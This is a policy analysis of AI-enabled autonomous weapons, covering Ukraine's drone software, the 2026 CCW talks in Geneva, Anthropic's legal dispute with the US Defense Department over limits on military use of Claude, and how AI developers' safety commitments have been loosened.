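The parts would be almost as hard to withdraw. The Fourth Law's module is a camera and a small computer board. DroneXL notes that the military drones use the same technology as civilian ones, including Raspberry Pi computers cheap enough for hobbyists. Skydio first developed its tracking software to film athletes. A ban strict enough to keep such parts from armies would also keep them from farmers, film crews and schools. The Russian drone with the Nvidia computer suggests that armies would still get them.

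Encryption and mission codes are more promising controls. Ukrainian companies encrypt their programs, and CSIS found that a rival can copy drone hardware within weeks but takes much longer to work out encrypted software. One widely used guidance system also needs a secret code before each mission. In principle, Ukraine could disable particular products when the war ends by no longer issuing codes and updates. Another company could still use the same method, though, since Ukrainian engineers saved time and money by starting from free, public software, and ZIR trained its program on public data.

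The danger would decrease a little with time, because recognition software becomes less accurate as armies change their camouflage, unless it is trained on new battlefield images. Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved companies train their programs on its large collection of labelled images inside a protected system. If the ministry closed this system after the war, the programs would gradually become less useful against a competent army. They would remain dangerous to people without camouflage or jammers, such as civilians, or a police force facing a criminal gang.

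The industry's more than 200 companies will want new customers when Ukraine's wartime orders fall, and thousands of soldiers will know how to use their products. An essay in The Lamp, an American magazine, argues that other countries have already imported the lessons of this drone war and that nobody will unlearn them. The title of LB.ua's interview-based article on drone autonomy, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), means "Development can no longer be stopped". That is probably true of the software, but it may still be possible to limit its use, as has happened with mustard gas even though countries still know how to make it.

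A realistic reversal would therefore keep the software but again require a person to approve each attack on human beings. This rule would be about as simple as the one against gas, but violations would be harder to detect. Everyone on a battlefield can recognise a gas attack, while a soldier killed by a drone looks the same whether or not anyone approved the attack, and the explosion usually destroys the drone's computer. Inspecting unused drones would be as hard as inspecting Perimeter, because only a few lines of code may make a weapon wait for approval, and a later update could remove them without any visible change.

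Records would help with part of this. A government could require control stations to store the image the operator saw and the time they approved the attack, and treat any strike without a record as a violation. Ukraine's defence ministry is well placed to demand this because it sets standards for the guidance modules it buys and is their makers' most important customer. It will have less influence once those companies depend on exports. During the war, however, requiring a working link for every approval would rule out the attacks that the software makes possible under jamming. The ministry therefore has the least reason to impose the rule while its influence over the makers is greatest.

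## International talks on autonomous weapons during the war in Ukraine

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been discussing rules on autonomous weapons that could bind both Ukraine and Russia, whereas a rule Ukraine sets for itself would bind only Ukraine. The talks began years before the full-scale invasion, but diplomats are now trying to limit weapons that armies may already be using.

### A forum in which any state can block a decision

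The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each covering one type of weapon and binding only the states that join it. One contains the weak limits on mines that led campaigners to seek the Ottawa Convention. Another, adopted in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Treaty supporters often cite this protocol as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon, but no army was relying on blinding lasers in 1995.

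The parties decide by consensus. The military powers are willing to take part because nobody can outvote them, and any rule they accept will cover the countries that make most of the weapons. But a single state can also block a proposal for as long as it likes, without persuading anyone else.

### From the 2019 principles to a draft text

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held their first meeting on them in 2014, and set up a formal group of government experts in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and governments should check the legality of new weapons. The principles ban nothing and do not specify how much control a person must have,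 so every major military power could accept them without changing its plans.

In December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a conference of the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Two years later the parties asked the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then revised a draft over several sessions.

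Under the draft, states would ban autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. ThePrint quotes the draft's central requirement as "context appropriate human judgment and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC's proposal would outlaw the drones that reportedly attacked whatever they found near Chasiv Yar, but a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles could remain legal, with limits on where and how long it operates.

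On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final report by consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to 日本時事新聞, the report excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing. This exclusion seems to cover terminal guidance, and therefore most of Ukraine's AI drones.

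The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" is very broad. A distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could supply the weapon with data. The word might also cover a drone that can choose its own targets but has a setting that makes it wait for approval.

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version omits references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability. The remaining measures include limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general legal principles, and that the text no longer included a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one.

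### Positions for and against a treaty

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed. Washington also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey share the view that existing law is enough. Russia has also argued that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests, JURIST reports. Israel has long held that autonomy may make attacks more accurate.

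China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could switch it off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and continue to develop more useful autonomous weapons. China abstained in October 2026 when a United Nations committee voted to urge negotiations.

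*Working paper* (2025), by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, lists more than 40 states as ready to negotiate, and Ukraine is not among them. Its absence does not prove that it opposes a treaty, but it has an obvious reason for caution, since a treaty that Ukraine obeyed and Russia ignored would leave Ukraine worse off.

The best case against a treaty combines the American argument with the problem of cheating. The law of war already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon, so using a machine that cannot tell them apart is illegal. A machine that can may make fewer mistakes than a frightened young soldier, and a ban would then remove the safer weapon. Inspectors would also struggle to detect violations, so a ban might restrain only honest governments.

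Supporters answer that existing law depends on a person's judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a man is surrendering, or whether an attack would harm too many civilians for its military value. But according to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". A commander who does not know what a weapon will hit can hardly judge beforehand whether the strike is lawful. Guidelines that are easy to revise are also easy to abandon. The United States, for example, cancelled its own limits on mines in 2025.

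The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that attack people and much weaker for weapons that attack missiles or other drones, which cannot surrender. Nobody has solved the problem of cheating, though the history of poison gas suggests that a simple rule can have some effect without inspections.

### How many states wanted binding rules

Several different totals circulated before and during the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

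| States | What they had supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | A UN committee's resolution of 29 October urging CCW parties to negotiate an instrument |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, by the count of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots |
| 98 | Supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, by the campaign's count during the conference |
| 76 | Moving to negotiations, as of early September |

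The first total comes from 日本時事新聞, the second from *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the third from JURIST and the fourth from Human Rights Watch. The UN vote included countries outside the CCW. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and nine countries abstained. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, omits that some of the 98 were only open to negotiating one. But even the lowest total included 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority.

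### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the conference is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

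On Friday the treaty's supporters began to make concessions. In the draft text, the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and then just an instrument. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had the experts "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

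日本時事新聞 compares the adopted document with the main proposals.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven pro-treaty states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

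The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Under the adopted decision, the experts must draft an instrument setting out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. They must also consider whether the law needs further development. In their 2028 report, they must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts work by consensus too, so the states that blocked the word "negotiate" can block that recommendation. Their first session begins on 1 March 2027, and they will meet for only twenty days before they report.

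Descriptions of this result differ widely. Løvold says the instrument has "no clear content". The foreign ministry of Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), says the effort to set firm rules "ran aground". It also quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half full or half empty.

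The document supports parts of each account. It contains no mandate to negotiate, as Løvold says, but it assigns the experts a subject and the task of writing an instrument, whereas previously they were only to collect elements for one. It confirms that the parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure but does not name the states responsible, so the evidence that Russia objected to particular words comes from people describing a closed meeting. Løvold's claim that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is too strong for the United States, which asked for an explicitly non-binding document and a five-year mandate and got neither, though both countries kept their veto.

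### How much the war explains

Opposition to a treaty predates the war. Kahn (2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents at the December 2021 conference. Cyprus Mail (2021) reports that the United States had previously pointed to the weapons' precision, much the same argument it made in 2026. In March 2022, about two weeks into the invasion, Stars and Stripes (2022) described years of delay by military powers such as Russia, "eager to bleed the clock". The war may have strengthened Russia's reasons for refusing a treaty, but Russia's behaviour in Geneva hardly changed.

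American policy changed during the war, though probably not because of events in Ukraine. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and, under a new administration, against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its delegation said the resolution risked leading to global governance, which it called "unwelcome and unhelpful". In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert connects the fading hopes for rules with the attitude of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who has promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin in September 2026 that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States was fighting Iran for part of that time, so that war may have contributed.

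Support for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 2025 working paper lists Finland as ready to negotiate, even though it was leaving the mine ban treaty for fear of Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which were leaving for the same reason, are not listed. Fear of invasion may therefore make a government more cautious about a treaty, but it does not by itself determine whether that government supports negotiations.

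Rivalry between states that are not fighting each other may matter more. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries signed even a non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* attributes the result to concern about losing a military advantage, which is a fear of a future war rather than an acute threat. The opponents in Geneva had never accepted a ban, so they were not overriding an earlier promise. The war in Ukraine has made the talks urgent, but most of the deadlock comes from the long-standing policies of a few military powers.

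### A treaty outside the CCW

Treaty supporters can avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere. A group of willing governments could write its own treaty, as governments did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or the UN General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some states might negotiate elsewhere if the CCW failed, according to Le Poidevin (2026). Løvold now thinks that states serious about regulation will have to do so. Their treaty could include the ICRC's two bans without the agreement of Russia or the United States.

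Such a treaty would bind only its members. 日本時事新聞 points out that if Japan joined a protocol that China, Russia, North Korea and the United States rejected, it would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. A government in that position might reasonably prefer weaker rules that its rivals would also accept, if they would accept any.

Treaties can influence countries that don't join them, as the mine ban influenced the United States for years. The 2017 nuclear ban has had no comparable influence. One likely reason is that mines were useful to the United States but not central to its plans, whereas nuclear weapons are central to the plans of every country that has them.

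Autonomous weapons are becoming central to military planning, at least in Ukraine. A treaty made without the main producers would therefore probably influence them less than the mine ban influenced the United States. It could still restrain countries that have not yet built such weapons, and give suppliers in member states a reason to refuse some orders. Its effect would depend partly on France and Germany, which have large arms industries. Both told the CCW in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, but neither has committed to a treaty outside it.

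## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military AI

A company that makes a dangerous technology can restrain a government without a treaty by refusing to sell it for certain purposes. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried this with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. It refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

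### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

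Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this prohibition. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do or switch off a model that the department had installed. If Anthropic had learned that the department had broken the terms, it could only have complained or sued.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy in a memo requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He titled one section of the memo "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

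Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, exchanged draft contract wording in polite emails from December to early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, implying that Claude endangered national security, or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without restrictions.

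Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write advertisements. The next day, 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

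Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The papers relied on a memo that Michael had finished the day before, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### The government's case

The government's main argument is that a private company should not decide how the military uses AI. Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and voters can remove a president who acts badly within those limits, but they cannot remove the head of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The department has many suppliers, and it could hardly plan a campaign if each of them prohibited different uses.

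A crisis makes this argument stronger. Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack has no time to call a company whose staff would know much less about what was happening.

Government lawyer Sharon Swingle also told the appeals court in Washington that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" beyond the two exceptions, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

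The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to installed models, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral views into the next version. At a hearing in July, government lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

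This worry is reasonable, because nobody can fully inspect a large model, but it applies to every AI supplier, including those that accept all lawful uses. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, found serious legal problems with the designation but still accepted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that the product was not good enough for autonomous weapons. Language models can act in ways their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when they work without supervision. Anthropic said its own training and testing had convinced it that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

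The risk from targeting errors grows with the scale of use. Suppose a program picks the right target 99 percent of the time. A unit that attacks ten targets a month would make about one mistake a year, and might come to trust the program completely. An air campaign against 1,000 targets a day would make about ten mistakes every day, and if the weapons were fully autonomous, nobody could catch those mistakes.

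Anthropic made a different argument about surveillance, saying that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". It may be lawful to collect a person's purchases, movements and online posts separately, but few agencies ever had the staff to combine them for millions of people. If software can do this with few staff, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it used to.

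Better AI models would weaken the case for Anthropic's exception on weapons, which Amodei based partly on the limits of "today's technology". But they would strengthen the case for the exception on mass surveillance, because they would make such surveillance easier.

Anthropic also argued that a supplier may decline work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company's model if it could not accept Anthropic's terms. This is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, because the seller does not control a customer who can buy elsewhere. The answer is less complete once a war has started, since replacing Claude would take months.

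NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. If so, accepting the exceptions would have restricted the department little in the near future, but Anthropic would also have had less need to insist on them. The two sides were arguing mainly about later uses and about which of them would need the other's permission.

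### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws that require challenges to be filed in different courts. The challenge to his use of Section 3252, a military procurement law, went to Lin in California. The challenge to his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
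| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk involves | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. The department could still stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means.

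On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

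Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which is aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Department rules call for a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary, but Hegseth had used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

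The ruling did not settle the argument about military AI. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its own supplier, and she did not order it to buy Claude or to accept Anthropic's two exceptions. She did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether such weapons were lawful. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

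The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the 2018 act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The judges held that the act requires no bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and may produce a model that will not do what the department wants. The department could refuse to install new versions, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that the need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections after the exclusion rather than before.

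Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. She had called the decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued in her dissent that "manipulate" must mean something deliberately deceptive because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

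The two rulings are partly compatible because section 3252 has the narrower definition. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that definition. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing criticism, while Katsas thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

The timing fits both explanations, since Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. Michael's memo supports Lin's view more, because Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The breadth of the punishment also favours her view, since a disagreement about weapons does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude. Katsas's explanation works better for the narrower measure before his court, which removed Claude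 only from the department's own supply chain. A customer has an obvious reason to drop a supplier that rejects an essential term, though not necessarily to call it a security threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, while other agencies may still buy it. Some of those agencies had become interested again well before the rulings. In April, news outlets reported that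 the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### What rivals accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth said that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order.

OpenAI generally allowed the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful purpose, but said that the agreement also set red lines on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The clause it published barred the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, under its own safety software, instead of installing them on weapons. Amodei told his staff in an internal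 memo that later leaked that the arrangement was "safety theater".

Critics objected that the surveillance terms allowed anything the law allowed. In early March OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. The new wording did not cover weapons. A few days later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned, saying that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

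How much OpenAI's weapons clause prohibits depends largely on the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, so a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may have exercised enough judgment even if the weapon then selects the individual targets.

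The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, who must assess most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and check that the weapons have passed realistic tests. Some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, do not need this review. The deputy secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need, which is when an acute threat makes careful testing hardest.

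A defense secretary can revise the directive without a vote in Congress. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the contract's limits. But the 2023 rules do not require a person to approve each attack, so even a contract that enforced them perfectly could allow some fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's exception would have ruled out the use of Claude in any fully autonomous weapon.

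### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The department began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for the work. The project continued with other companies, and Maven grew into a system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. The software company Palantir built most of that system.

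*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says people make the final decisions.

One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The department had not published its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part,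 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Amodei's answer is consistent with the evidence in the California case that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. It also shows how little a supplier can learn about whether a customer keeps to its terms. Outsiders, who know even less, do not know whether Claude suggested targets, ranked them or only summarised documents, how many people checked each target, or how often those people rejected its output. If many teams worked at once, each may have had far longer than 86 seconds. Without these facts, nobody can say whether human approval in Iran was a real check or the illusion that Andrew Hoskins describes in Ukraine.

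None of this reported use would have broken Anthropic's terms, which excluded weapons that act without human approval but not software that helps a person choose what to bomb. If over-reliance on AI did contribute to the deaths in Minab, Anthropic's exception would not have prevented that, because the system kept a person in charge of each strike.

### Whether wartime need caused the dispute

The department first made its demand in autumn 2025, and Hegseth turned it into policy seven weeks before the attack on Iran. The United States was not facing defeat then, and it did not face conquest by Iran after the attack. The gain from removing Anthropic's restrictions was also small if, as Hegseth said, other suppliers would accept his terms, because the gain in the inequality should be measured against the best alternative, which here was another company's model.

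The approaching war may explain why Hegseth allowed only three days for an answer, since officials were presumably planning the attack during February. But none of the documents Lin describes gives this as a reason, and the operation Michael complained about was apparently the one in Venezuela.

The dispute more closely resembles the preparations states make before a war. Admiral Stark planned unrestricted submarine warfare months before Pearl Harbor, and five European countries left the mine ban while they were still allowed to leave. If Anthropic's terms would bind the department during a war, it has a similar incentive to remove them beforehand, when changing suppliers is merely inconvenient. The comparison has limits, because Finland and Poland feared invasion by a neighbour, while Hegseth was securing freedom of action for the world's strongest military.

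It is also unclear whether the department has overridden any restraint of its own. It has removed a supplier's right to object, but it says it does not plan the uses that Anthropic objected to. It would be overriding its own restraint if, for example, it decided to field an autonomous weapon despite the reviews and tests in Directive 3000.09. Anthropic kept its commitment under heavy pressure. It estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

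The war had a clearer effect on the courts. In April the D.C. Circuit cited the fighting as a reason not to interfere, and the designation under the 2018 act has stayed in force since. In September the majority based its decision on the meaning of the act, which does not change when a war ends. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns that reading, a future secretary could use it in peacetime against any AI supplier that refuses a military use on safety grounds.

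## AI developers' safety commitments in a great-power conflict

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may do with a finished model. AI developers have also made promises about their own work, such as which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. In a conflict between the United States and China, developers might drop these promises because they fear a Chinese rival or because the government orders them to.

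### Escape clauses tied to rivals

All three of the leading American developers make some of their safety promises depend on what their competitors do.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July, the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its own plans include keeping at least its present protections against people who want to make biological weapons. Its promises to delay development are narrower. They cover "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and they apply in two situations:

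- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

A secret Chinese military programme could prevent both conditions from being met, because Anthropic could not show that its rivals were far behind or that they were safe. Anthropic might still pause. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

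Neither these conditions nor the rules for changing the policy mention war or government orders. Anthropic hardly needs a wartime exception, because it can rewrite the policy. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic need not give advance notice of a change, but it must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

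In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, an adjustment must not increase overall risk. OpenAI has said that it would announce any adjustment. Its leadership makes the decision, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a committee of the board. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

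The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once one company has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, each further model of this kind adds less danger than the one before, so each company could reasonably conclude that its own release changed little. However, read literally, OpenAI's clause requires a rival to release a system, so rumours of a hidden military programme would not be enough.

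The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the broadest clause of the three. Under that clause, Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, even if no particular event has occurred.

Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so in a crisis it could lawfully weaken its safeguards before telling the public.

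Exceptions for governments are mostly in other documents, such as contracts and usage policies. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it would let selected government agencies use Claude for some purposes it otherwise prohibits, including analyzing foreign intelligence.

### Earlier retreats

In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. Google's new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law but do not rule out weapons. OpenAI had already removed a general ban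 on "military and warfare" uses from its rules in January 2024, explaining that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing AI development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military uses the same day, but Anthropic cited competition as its reason, and a comprehensive rewrite of the policy must have been under way long before the ultimatum.

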